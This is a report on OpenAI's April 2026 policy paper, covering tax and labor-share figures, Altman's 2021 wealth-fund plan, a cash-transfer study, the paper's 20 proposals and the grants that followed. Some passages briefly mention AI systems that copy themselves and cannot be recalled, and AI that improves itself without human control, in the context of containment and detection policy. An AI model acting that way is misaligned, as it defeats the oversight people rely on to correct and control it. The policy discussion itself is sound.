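# OpenAI's "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age": the April 2026 proposals and what became of them

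## OpenAI, AI and the taxes on work at the start of 2026

"Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" is a 13-page paper that OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, published on April 6, 2026. It suggests ways for governments to prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when they have AI assistance. Its policy ideas range from a public wealth fund to a shorter working week. The paper drew attention largely because it came from OpenAI. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported that a company with an enormous stake in the outcome was calling for a rethink of the tax system, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was likening the ideas to the New Deal of the 1930s.

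### OpenAI before the paper

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and reorganized in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must advance its stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders. The Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace any of them, but it held only 26 percent of the shares at the reorganization. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

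OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26 percent stake at about $130 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. Five months later, on March 31, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that investors had committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion of the $122 billion, but $35 billion of its investment depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

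OpenAI's main product was ChatGPT, which had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers. The company also sold other companies access to its models and had a coding agent, Codex, with about 2 million weekly users. Revenue was $2 billion a month, more than 40 percent of it from business customers. But Fortune (2026) noted in June that OpenAI was losing money because of what it spent on building its systems.

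That spring, OpenAI was expected to sell shares to the public later in the year, according to Quartz's *OpenAI just closed the biggest funding round in Silicon Valley history* (2026). In June it filed confidentially with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, but warned that "it may be a while", as quoted in Morningstar's *OpenAI joins the mega-AI lab IPO race, but timing is uncertain*. By August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, was telling staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). The latest report, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), puts the listing in the first half of 2027 but names no source. According to the same report, OpenAI is meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after finding too few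 investors at $1.4 trillion.

### Where federal revenue comes from

The US government took in $5.2 trillion in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September. The amounts below come from *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that makes budget projections for Congress.

| Source | Billions of dollars | Share of revenue | What the tax falls on | What it funds |
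|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income tax | 2,656 | 51% | Wages, and also interest, dividends, capital gains and many business profits | General spending |
| Payroll tax | 1,748 | 33% | Wages and salaries | Social Security, Medicare's hospital insurance, unemployment insurance |
| Corporate income tax | 452 | 9% | Company profits | General spending |
| Customs duties | 195 | 4% | Imports | General spending |
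| Other | 183 | 3% | Fuel, alcohol, large estates and so on | Mostly general spending |

The payroll tax matters most for what follows because it funds specific programs. It raised $1,709 billion in fiscal 2024, of which $1,260 billion was for Social Security, the public pension and disability program, and $387 billion was for Medicare's hospital insurance (Ready, Salazar and Verboon 2025, *Revenues*). The rates are 12.4 percent of wages for Social Security, up to a yearly ceiling ($184,500 in 2026), and 2.9 percent for Medicare, with no ceiling. Employer and worker each pay half, but research has found that employers recover their half by paying lower wages, according to *Where Does Federal Tax Revenue Come From?* from the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. More than four-fifths of taxpayers pay more in payroll tax than in income tax.

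The corporate tax, by contrast, provides a smaller share of federal revenue than it did in the 1950s and 1960s, when it brought in 20 to 25 percent. Congress cut the rate from 35 to 21 percent in 2017, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities estimates that the tax law of July 2025 cut corporate taxes by roughly another $700 billion over ten years. Part of the long decline occurred because many businesses now pass their profits directly to their owners, so the tax on those profits is counted as individual income tax.

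The federal government taxes wages and capital gains very differently. Suppose a nurse earns $80,000 and an investor's OpenAI shares rise by $80,000 in the same year. The nurse and the hospital each pay half of the $12,240 payroll tax on the salary, and the hospital withholds income tax from every paycheck. The investor owes no payroll tax on the gain, and no income tax until selling the shares. If the investor sells after holding them for more than a year, the federal rate is at most 20 percent, plus 3.8 percent for people with high incomes, whereas the top rate on wages is 37 percent. If the investor dies still holding the shares, the heirs' taxable gain starts from the shares' value on that day, so nobody pays income tax on the earlier rise.

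OpenAI's own owners illustrate the scale. Take the $122 billion of new money out of the spring valuation, compare the remainder with the October figure, and the existing holders were over $200 billion richer on paper in five months. The tax on that, for those holders who are taxable, waits for a sale. (A public listing would make selling far easier, and would in that sense bring the tax forward.)

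### The labor share and the payroll tax

The labor share is the part of income that goes to workers rather than to owners. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series measures it as workers' pay and benefits divided by the dollar value of the sector's output. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search site, reported that the first estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was 54.1 percent, a record low, compared with 65 percent in the early 1950s. The bureau later lowered that estimate to 53.7 percent and put the second quarter at 52.8 percent, according to *A new low for American workers*, an article in the newsletter Popular Information. The article describes the figure as a share of the whole economy, but it covers only business output. In the third quarter the share fell another 0.7 percent (not percentage points), according to the index the bureau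 published in November.

Most of the fall happened too early for AI to explain it. The share was 63.9 percent in early 2000 and about 56 percent in 2017, an estimate based on the bureau's index and published percentages. So around 8 of the 11 points lost since 2000 were gone five years before ChatGPT was released. AI may have contributed to the rapid recent drop, but this series alone is not enough to tell.

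Whatever the cause, a shift from wages to profits is a problem for a government that relies on payroll tax. According to CBO's figures for 2025, wages and salaries were 42.3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) and payroll taxes were 5.8 percent, so each dollar of wages yielded about 14 cents of payroll tax, before any income tax. Domestic corporate profits were 11.3 percent of GDP and corporate tax was 1.5 percent, or about 13 cents on the dollar. This somewhat understates the tax on profits, because some profits go to businesses whose owners pay individual income tax on them instead. If $100 billion moved from wages to profits, payroll tax would fall by about $14 billion and corporate tax would rise by nearly as much. The government would also lose the income tax on those wages, but would recover some of it when shareholders collected dividends or sold their shares.

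The total loss of tax revenue might be modest, but Social Security and Medicare's hospital insurance would lose dedicated money, while the extra corporate tax would go into the general budget. Congress would have to vote to make up the difference.

Spending on Social Security and Medicare would not shrink to match, at least not soon. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) explains that a new retiree's Social Security benefit follows wages, so weak wages eventually mean smaller benefits. But current retirees' benefits follow prices, and CBO assumes that in the long run Medicare's cost per person grows somewhat faster than GDP per person, regardless of who receives the income. The programs are under strain even without AI. CBO projects that in 2036 Social Security alone will cost $2,747 billion, more than the $2,666 billion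 that all payroll taxes will bring in.

The Congressional Budget Office projects that wages will stay at about 42 percent of GDP through 2036 while profits drift down to 10 percent, so its forecast shows no shift toward capital. It assumes that AI will add only 0.1 percentage point a year to growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined).

Payroll taxes raised 5 percent more from October 2025 through April 2026 than in the same months a year earlier, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). Labor's share of income can fall while payroll tax revenue rises, provided the economy grows enough. Corporate tax revenue fell by 23 percent over the same period, probably because of the 2025 tax law. By the end of June the shortfall had reached $86 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion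 in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). This seriously complicates any expectation that profits will replace wages as a source of revenue, because the government was collecting less from profits just as the labor share reached its low. The full-year deficit was $1.99 trillion, the largest in five years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026), so there was little room to absorb a further loss of revenue.

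### What AI had done to jobs and pay

The case for preparing rests on what AI will do to work, but economists did not agree on what it had already done. *Getting to all-of-the-above*, a June 2026 review from the Washington think tank Brookings, reported "no consensus on AI's job effects so far", partly because so much else was affecting the economy at the same time.

Some of the most careful studies found that AI had almost no effect on work. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with official records of their earnings and hours, and found no significant effect on either in any of the occupations. In October 2025, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and Brookings reported no discernible disruption to the mix of American occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's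 release.

The main evidence on the other side concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll processor. They found that among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment fell 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment did not fall among older workers in the same occupations, and employers adjusted through hiring rather than pay.

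These findings can all be true, because workers in their early twenties in a handful of occupations are too few to change a national total much, and the Danish records stop before coding agents came into wide use. The payroll result is more worrying but harder to interpret, since technology firms had over-hired during the pandemic and were cutting back in the same years. All of this research measures the effects of AI systems much weaker than those on sale by the end of 2026.

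The 2026 job figures were mixed. Unemployment averaged 4.3 percent in 2025 and stood at 4.4 percent in February 2026, when the economy lost 92,000 jobs, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*. Meta laid off 700 people in March and 8,000 in May, and attributed the second round to a shift toward AI. Brookings notes that some observers saw such announcements as "AI washing", a respectable excuse for undoing earlier over-hiring. Expectations were gloomier than the figures, with 55 percent of business leaders and 68 percent of investors in surveys that year expecting less entry-level hiring. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, warned of disruption to "most existing jobs" within a few years.

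Given this spread, Dynan and colleagues worked through four scenarios for the next 30 years without assigning odds to them. In the mildest, productivity grows half a percentage point a year faster than CBO expects, nobody loses work, and everyone's income rises in proportion. Federal debt ends up 39 percentage points of GDP lower than it otherwise would. Only 2 of those points come from higher revenue relative to GDP, while 30 come from spending growing more slowly than the economy. The economists doubt that politicians would allow that for so long.

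In the harshest scenario, productivity grows a percentage point faster, employment falls by 6 percent, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the top fifth of the income distribution. Unemployment rises by only 2 percentage points, to a little over 6 percent if it starts from CBO's long-run rate, because most of the people who stop working leave the labor force. Payroll tax revenue would still lag behind the fast-growing economy, since none of the extra income would be wages.

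## OpenAI's economic proposals from 2021 to early 2026

Sam Altman was writing about income moving from labor to capital five years before OpenAI's paper. In "Moore's Law for Everything", an essay published on March 16, 2021, Altman (2021) predicted that software would do more and more of the work people do, that the price of many kinds of labor would fall toward zero, and that most people would end up worse off if policy stayed the same. He thought that taxing income had not worked very well against inequality and would work much worse once many jobs created little economic value. He wanted to tax companies and land instead, because he expected them to hold most of the wealth.

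### The American Equity Fund

Under Altman's plan, every company above a certain valuation, which he did not specify, would give a national fund new shares worth 2.5 percent of its market value each year. A company worth $100 billion would issue $2.5 billion in new shares and pay no cash. Its existing owners would bear the cost because their stake would shrink each year, to about 78 percent of the company after ten years. Landowners would pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land each year, in dollars. The fund would distribute the shares and dollars to all citizens over 18, who could use them as they liked.

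Altman estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade. He started with $50 trillion of value in US companies and $30 trillion in private land, assumed that both would double in ten years, and subtracted 15 percent because the tax would make the assets worth less to their owners. A 2.5 percent tax on the resulting $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, with roughly $8,500 in shares and $5,100 in cash.

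Without the doubling, the payment would have been half as large, or $6,800 at 2021 values after the same 15 percent reduction. The estimate also includes the value of all US companies, although only large ones would pay. And it divides all the proceeds among adults, leaving nothing for Social Security, Medicare or other government spending. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's hope that the two taxes might eventually replace most others.

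The full rates would apply only once GDP had grown by 50 percent from the day the law passed. The most recent growth of that size had taken 13 years, but Altman expected AI to make it much faster.

Altman preferred a charge paid in shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them abroad. He also thought citizens who owned shares would want the country's companies to do well. Another advantage is that the charge would not depend on anyone selling an asset, unlike the existing capital gains tax.

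He foresaw several problems with the tax and had answers to most of them. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would still pay if it earned enough of its revenue in America. A private company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue could let the tax build up for a limited number of years until it listed its shares, or settle in cash if it stayed private for long. If land sales in a district differed too much from the official valuations, the government would reassess the whole district. A constitutional amendment would limit the tax to a fixed range so that voters could not keep raising their own payments. The law would also forbid people to sell or borrow against future payments. But he offered no remedy for what he called a larger problem, that companies would have a reason to pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it in growth.

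### The OpenResearch cash study

Altman also helped pay for an experiment on what people do with a regular cash income. He had written in an earlier blog post that the loss of "traditional jobs" to technology could make a universal basic income necessary, according to CBS News. He and OpenAI gave more than $24 million to the project, which the lab OpenResearch ran independently of them, The 19th (2024) reported.

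The researchers enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in 19 counties of northern Illinois and north central Texas. Household incomes were at most three times the federal poverty line and averaged $29,900. Most participants joined after receiving a letter that offered "$50 or more" a month. The researchers randomly chose 1,000 of them to receive an unconditional, tax-free $1,000 a month from November 2020 through October 2023. The other 2,000 received $50 a month as a control group. About 96 percent of participants were still answering the main survey near the end, a high rate for a study of this length.

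Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, measured the effects on work, using state earnings records as well as surveys. The same team covered spending in Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, and health in Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), *Does Income Affect Health?*

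| Outcome | Effect of $1,000 a month, compared with $50 |
|---|---|
| Participant's own income, not counting the transfers | About $1,800 a year lower |
| Share of participants in the labor market | 4.1 percentage points lower |
| Participant's working time | 1 to 2 hours a week less |
| Household spending | At least $300 a month more, mainly on housing, food and cars |
| Net worth | Almost no change, as higher debt offset higher savings |
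| Stress and food security | Large improvements that did not last |
| Medical care | More hospital, emergency and dental visits |
| Physical health | No improvement |
| Mental health | No improvement after the first year |

Participants' partners cut their hours by about as much as the participants did. For every dollar of transfers, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents. Bartik and colleagues estimate, after correcting for spending that people forgot to report, that households spent another 56 to 74 cents of each dollar, so the lower income and higher spending together account for most of the money. The extra free time went mainly to leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in job quality and no significant rise in the number of people who started a business, although more were interested in doing so. They call the effect on work moderate and calculate that it reduced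 tax revenue only modestly.

The average may hide a difference by age. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* reports that recipients in their twenties worked 1.84 fewer hours a week but spent 1.08 more hours in higher education. The researchers detected no effect on employment among people aged 30 to 40. The center warns that a study with so many comparisons will produce some of these patterns by chance, and Vivalt and colleagues found no significant effect on the number of degrees completed.

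Smaller trials have generally had better employment results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, covers 30 randomized US pilots with published employment results and finds that the payments raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But only four of the 30 gave payments to at least 500 people. The OpenResearch result deserves more weight than most of the others because of its size, its three years of payments and its use of official earnings records.

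The study is useful but limited evidence about the American Equity Fund. Its $12,000 a year is close to the $13,500 Altman had in mind, and most recipients did not stop working. They did not become healthier or wealthier in any lasting way, and OpenResearch concluded that cash alone cannot solve problems such as chronic illness, a lack of childcare or the high cost of housing. However, the experiment gave money to 1,000 people for three years in an economy with plenty of jobs, while Altman's essay was about permanent payments to everyone at a time when much paid work has gone. Such a trial cannot show how paying every adult would affect prices and wages, or how people would live on $1,000 a month if they could not find work.

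The experiment offers a little evidence about Altman's prediction that his fund would be enormously popular and that politicians who backed it early would be too. The money had no effect on political participation and changed political preferences very little, according to an abstract on *New Research*, the web page of Sarah Miller, one of the economists. But the payments were gifts from nonprofits, and voters may react differently to money from a government.

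### What OpenAI asked of governments from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's own policy documents covered other subjects. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his fellow founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever discussed how to control the technology. They suggested that governments set up a joint project for the leading developers, or that the developers agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. They also expected the world to need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict their use. Companies working on less capable models would not need licenses or audits. They expected astonishing economic growth, but proposed no tax or payment to share it.

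By January 2025, when OpenAI published its Economic Blueprint, *AI in America*, its emphasis had moved to competition with China and building infrastructure. OpenAI asked the federal government to speed up permits in special AI economic zones, spend far more on power lines, and support private investment with purchase commitments and credit guarantees. It also proposed exempting AI companies from state rules on national security risks if they volunteered to have federal agencies test their models for the same risks.

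The Blueprint discusses sharing the benefits of AI at length, but the benefits it describes are mostly jobs, growth and access to the technology. The closest it comes to redistribution is a proposal to require AI companies to give "meaningful amounts of compute" (computing power) to public universities.

Two months later OpenAI developed the regulatory bargain further in a submission to the White House, which was preparing an AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, complained that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year, and asked for "relief" from them. Under his proposal, companies that joined a voluntary federal program would receive protection from liability, including federal preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models, such as those in the California bill SB 1047. Lehane conceded in a footnote that only Congress could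 override state laws in this way. He also asked the government to protect AI companies' ability to train on copyrighted material, revise export controls so that American AI would spread among friendly countries, and buy more AI for its own agencies.

The submission mentions a sovereign wealth fund, which the Trump administration had already proposed. Lehane supported it, alongside tax credits, loans and government guarantees, as a way to get data center builders enough capital. Unlike the fund Altman proposed in 2021, which would have taken shares from companies and given them to citizens, the fund OpenAI endorsed in 2025 would have invested public money in the industry, and Lehane did not propose that it pay citizens.

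In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI returned to the subject of superintelligence. It distinguished AI at about the existing level, which it thought needed little new regulation, from superintelligence, which might require governments to work closely together on dangers such as bioterrorism and self-improving AI. It said AI at the existing level should not face a "50-state patchwork" of rules. This request was broader than those of January and March, which had concerned security risks from frontier models. OpenAI also asked governments to use industrial policy to build defenses against misuse, much as the cybersecurity industry grew around the internet, and asked the leading labs to agree on safety standards.

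In this document the company also came closest to Altman's old subject. It warned that the economic transition might be very difficult and said it was possible that "the fundamental socioeconomic contract will have to change". The only content it suggested for a new contract was wide access to AI, which it compared to electricity, clean water and food.

### New and missing ideas in April 2026

The April 2026 paper filled part of that gap. OpenAI's own summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, includes a Public Wealth Fund, a shift of taxes toward capital, safety nets that expand automatically when AI disrupts work, benefits that follow workers from job to job, and support for people who care for relatives. None of these was in the four documents of 2023 to 2025. The paper was the first in this series in which OpenAI, as a company, suggested that anyone pay more tax.

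Much of the rest repeated earlier proposals. OpenAI had called for a larger electricity grid and wider access to AI in 2025, and for audits of the most powerful systems in 2023. Some of the older ideas came back in a weaker form. In 2023 the company proposed an international authority that could restrict the use of dangerous systems. The 2026 list instead proposes a network of AI institutes that would share information, coordinate testing and respond to crises. The list doesn't include a limit on the yearly growth of AI capability. It also omits relief from state laws, which OpenAI pursued separately.

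The largest omission from the 2026 paper is the figures Altman gave in 2021: two tax rates, the amount of GDP growth that would bring them fully into force, and a payment per adult. The paper's sentence on taxes, which Fortune (2026) quotes in full, gives no rates. It says that policymakers "could" rely more on taxes on capital gains "at the top", on corporate income or on "sustained AI-driven returns", and suggests "exploring" taxes related to automated labor. It no longer includes the tax on land or the annual levy on companies' market value. The fund remains, and The Next Web (2026) reported that AI companies would provide part of its starting money, but OpenAI's summary does not say how much they would contribute or how much citizens would receive.

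OpenAI described its 2026 ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and Altman had called his 2021 plan a conversation starter too. But the 2021 plan was specific enough for readers to check its arithmetic and calculate what it would cost any given company. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. At that valuation, a 2.5 percent levy would come to about $21 billion in shares a year, nearly as much as the company's revenue of $2 billion a month. As a private company, OpenAI could have put off paying for some years. A higher corporate income tax, by contrast, would cost it nothing until it made a profit.

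## April 6, 2026: what the paper says and how it was released

### The case OpenAI made

OpenAI opened the paper with its definition of superintelligence and a claim about timing. A superintelligent AI must outperform the smartest humans "even when they are assisted by AI", as quoted in Patheos' *OpenAI's Proposed "Industrial Policy"*. An AI that beats an unaided chemist does not qualify if a chemist with AI tools can still do better. Once an AI does qualify, an employer has little reason to keep a person on the task, which helps explain why a company that builds AI was writing about taxes and benefits.

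OpenAI claimed that the transition had already begun. As The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* summarizes the argument, AI had progressed from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours, and would soon manage projects that take months if progress continued. That is a big assumption, because a month of full-time work is about 170 hours, so the jump from hours to months is larger than the jump from minutes to hours. OpenAI also wrote that no one knew exactly how the transition would unfold. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) pointed out on the day of release that superintelligence did not yet exist.

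OpenAI took the American response to industrialization as its historical model. In a passage that Nathan Gardels quotes at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI credits the Progressive Era of the early 1900s and the New Deal of the 1930s with adapting the social contract to electricity, the combustion engine and mass production, through labor protections, safety standards, safety nets and wider education. OpenAI thought superintelligence would require "an even more ambitious form of industrial policy", and soon, because early choices would affect who benefits for decades. The comparison is apt in one respect for the tax proposals, because Social Security, which depends on the payroll tax, is a New Deal program.

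Industrial policy usually means government support for particular industries, but OpenAI used the term much more broadly. It accepted that markets work well "in normal times", but argued that a new technology can create opportunities and risks that existing institutions cannot handle. Governments would then use research funding, workforce training, targeted regulation and their power to shape markets. OpenAI wanted nongovernmental institutions to test new approaches first and measure the results, and governments to then expand whatever worked.

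OpenAI wanted the new policy to spread prosperity, reduce risks and give people wide access to AI. It accepted "common-sense AI regulation" to address the risks, as long as it did not entrench existing companies. OpenAI wanted everyone to have access to useful, affordable AI, but not necessarily to the most powerful models, some of which might need controls for safety.

In its 2025 documents, OpenAI had treated wide access as the main way to share the benefits of AI, but in the new paper it acknowledged that access might not be enough. The Decoder quotes its warning of a risk that "economic gains concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI", even as use of the technology spreads. The finance trade publication CFO Dive reports that OpenAI also listed job losses, misuse and a greater concentration of power among the dangers. The warning about concentrated gains is the reason for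 the tax and wealth fund proposals, since redistribution would be unnecessary if using AI were enough to give people a fair share.

### The 20 proposals

The two tables below combine OpenAI's list of the proposals with The Decoder's longer summary and other press reports. "Not stated" and "none" mean that none of these sources gives the information. OpenAI called the first part "Building an Open Economy".

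| Proposal | What it involves | Who would act | Rate, size, date or funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker voice | A formal say for workers in how AI is used at work | Employers | None |
| AI-first entrepreneurs | Small grants, model contracts and shared services for workers who start businesses | Worker organizations as go-betweens; funder not stated | No grant size |
| Right to AI | Free or cheap basic access to AI, with training | Not stated | None |
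| Modernized tax base | More reliance on taxing capital, and possibly automated labor | Policymakers | No rates |
| Public Wealth Fund | A national investment fund that could pay its returns to citizens | Policymakers and AI companies | No size or payment; funding left open |
| Faster grid expansion | More power generation and high-voltage lines | Government and private partners | No total; data centers would pay for their own energy |
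| Efficiency dividends | Better benefits, higher pay or shorter hours out of AI savings | Employers and unions | 32-hour week at full pay; no length for the pilots |
| Adaptive safety nets | Extra support that starts and stops automatically | Government | No thresholds or amounts |
| Portable benefits | Health, retirement and training benefits that follow workers between jobs | Not stated | None |
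| Human-centered work | More jobs in care and education, and a "family benefit" for caregivers | Not stated | No benefit amount |
| Faster scientific discovery | A spread-out network of AI-equipped laboratories | Universities, community colleges, hospitals and regional research centers | None |

The second part is "Building a Resilient Society".

| Proposal | What it involves | Who would act | Rate, size, date or funding |
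|---|---|---|---|
| Safety systems for emerging risks | Tools against the misuse of AI in hacking and biology | Public buyers, standards bodies and insurers, who would create a market | None |
| AI trust stack | Ways to verify where AI content and actions come from | Not stated | None |
| Audits of frontier models | Checks before and after release, for a few companies only | Governments and auditors | None |
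| Containment playbooks | Plans for limiting harm from AI systems that nobody can recall | Governments and AI companies | None |
| Mission-aligned governance | Company structures with public-interest duties, and charitable giving | Frontier AI companies | "Significant" giving; no amount |
| Guardrails for government use | Legal and technical limits on how officials use AI | Governments | None |
| Public input | Published rules for how models should behave, and representative consultation | AI developers and governments | None |
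| Incident reporting | Reports of failures, misuse and near misses | AI companies and an unspecified authority | None |
| International network | AI institutes that share information and coordinate tests | National AI institutes | None |

The 32-hour week is the only figure in either table, and none of the proposals has a start date. The proposals for the power grid and the laboratories are industrial policy in the usual sense, but most people would call a family benefit or portable health insurance social policy.

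Most of the proposals would need governments to act. AI companies could adopt some by themselves, including one on corporate governance that would require little change at OpenAI. The Decoder gives the example of a public benefit corporation that commits to sharing the benefits of AI, including through long-term charitable giving. OpenAI's business was already a public benefit corporation, partly owned by a nonprofit foundation.

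### How firmly OpenAI proposed them

OpenAI offered these exploratory ideas to start a discussion, not as final recommendations. In its website announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company invited others to refine, challenge or choose among them "through the democratic process".

Some press reports made the proposals sound firmer than they were. The Decoder wrote that the paper "calls for" higher taxes on capital gains, but the paper's sentence, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), begins "Policymakers could rebalance the tax base". OpenAI was more definite that any increase "should be paired with wage-linked incentives" for companies that keep and retrain workers, according to CFO Dive.

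Axios and The Next Web both reported that AI companies would provide part of the Public Wealth Fund's starting money. In the passage that Gardels quotes, however, OpenAI wrote only that policymakers and AI companies "should work together to determine" how to fund it. This would give AI companies a say in where the money came from, but it does not commit them to paying any of it.

No individual signed the paper. Goldman attributes it to OpenAI's global affairs team, which Lehane leads. OpenAI wrote in its policy newsletter that its policy and research teams developed the ideas together. Both accounts can be true, since researchers may have contributed ideas to a text that policy staff wrote.

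### The release

OpenAI published the paper on a Monday, as Congress was preparing to debate AI legislation, according to The Next Web. Altman presented it in a half-hour interview with Mike Allen and Jim VandeHei of the news site Axios (2026). He named cyberattacks and biological attacks as the two most immediate threats from AI, and said it was "totally possible" that new models would enable a world-shaking cyberattack that year. He expected AI to help cure a number of diseases, but warned that the danger of terrorists using it to create new pathogens was, or soon would be, "no longer a theoretical thing".

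The second part of the paper covers both of these threats, which have little to do with taxes or working hours. Five of the six ideas that Axios picked out as the most provocative came from the first part. The other was the containment playbooks, which OpenAI proposed for systems that "cannot be easily recalled" because they act on their own and can copy themselves.

Altman told Axios that some of the ideas would be good and some bad, and that he wanted to start a serious debate. Axios nevertheless introduced the paper as a "detailed blueprint" for taxing, regulating and redistributing, which is hard to reconcile with a document that contains no tax rates. Axios disclosed a commercial agreement under which OpenAI uses part of Axios's archive, provides it with AI tools and helps pay for its expansion into new cities. Axios said it has editorial independence.

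That afternoon Altman discussed the ideas again at an online event for the OpenAI Forum, a community that the company says has 70,000 members. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, and Adrien Ecoffet, a researcher, joined him.

On the same day, The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI that had taken a year and a half. Goldman reports that it raised questions about Altman's trustworthiness on several subjects, including AI safety. She does not suggest that either publication was timed to coincide with the other. But the timing was awkward for OpenAI because Altman was the public face of the paper, and Goldman found that many readers were already asking how far to trust the company's motives.

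Lehane openly acknowledged one of those motives five weeks later. In Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026), he argued that hostile politics could badly hurt AI companies unless they found ways to share the wealth they create, as Alaska shares its oil and gas revenue with residents. He also thought the companies and the government depended on each other so heavily that they might need a new kind of public-private body to manage the relationship.

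### The workshop, the feedback and the grants

OpenAI promised to follow the paper with discussions at a new "Workshop" in Washington, an email address for feedback, and a pilot program of fellowships and research grants. The grants would be worth up to $100,000. OpenAI also offered up to $1 million in API credits, which pay for using its models through other software.

The plan for the Workshop predated the paper. Albergotti (2025) had reported it nine months earlier in *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals*, describing the office as both a hub for OpenAI's policy ambitions and a showroom for its products. The Workshop opened in mid-May. OpenAI announced the opening in its newsletter issue *Intelligence as a Utility* and said it would host conversations about who will benefit from AI, as well as training for officials, workers and teachers. The first week consisted entirely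 of training, with sessions for high school students, older adults and veterans.

By June 9 OpenAI had stopped accepting submissions by email, after receiving more than 400 responses. It did not publish them or summarize what people thought of the ideas. In August it gave the same figure for the people and organizations that had responded to its call for grant proposals, so it is unclear how many responses were comments on the paper and how many were requests for money.

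Organizations could apply for grants from May 12 to June 28. Each applicant had to identify a specific proposal in the paper and explain how its project would "develop, evaluate, or challenge" it, according to OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026).

OpenAI announced 14 winners on August 17 in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). They share $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each, plus up to $1 million in API credits. By comparison, Altman and OpenAI gave more than $24 million to the OpenResearch study. The April announcement had also mentioned fellowships, but all the August awards went to projects led by organizations.

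The American winners come from across the political spectrum, as Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, notes. Others are in Europe, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea. Nine of the 14 projects concern the economy, and several of them address gaps in the paper directly:

- The Tax Foundation will study how AI could change the balance between wages, profits and capital gains as sources of revenue, and will compare ways of taxing them.
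- The conservative American Enterprise Institute and the liberal Urban Institute will run a joint commission that links signs of disruption in the job market to policy responses.
- The Progressive Policy Institute will design benefits that belong to the person rather than the job, including a "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes.
- The European Centre for International Political Economy will compare forms of shared ownership, including social wealth funds and employee shareholding.
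- The Abundance Institute will compare how US states can expand their electricity supply to serve data centers while bringing local benefits.

The five projects on resilience are more varied. The Institute for Security and Technology will work out how to recognize an AI system that is improving itself without human control, and when companies should alert the government. The Nuclear Threat Initiative will examine whether countries can legally share information about the biological risks of AI. Yonsei University in Seoul will use AI to assess how well South Korea's parliament oversees the government.

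None of the 14 descriptions mentions a shorter working week, a formal say for workers or audits of frontier models. None describes a trial that would give workers a payment or shorter hours. Singapore's Nanyang Technological University comes closest, with AI agents that simulate how households would respond to government transfers, but it will check the simulations against data from past policies. OpenAI wrote in the paper that it wanted nongovernmental institutions to pilot new approaches and measure what works. The grants mostly fund research and design, which is probably all that $71,000 and six months allow. OpenAI expects the results in 2027.

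## Taxing capital and automated labor

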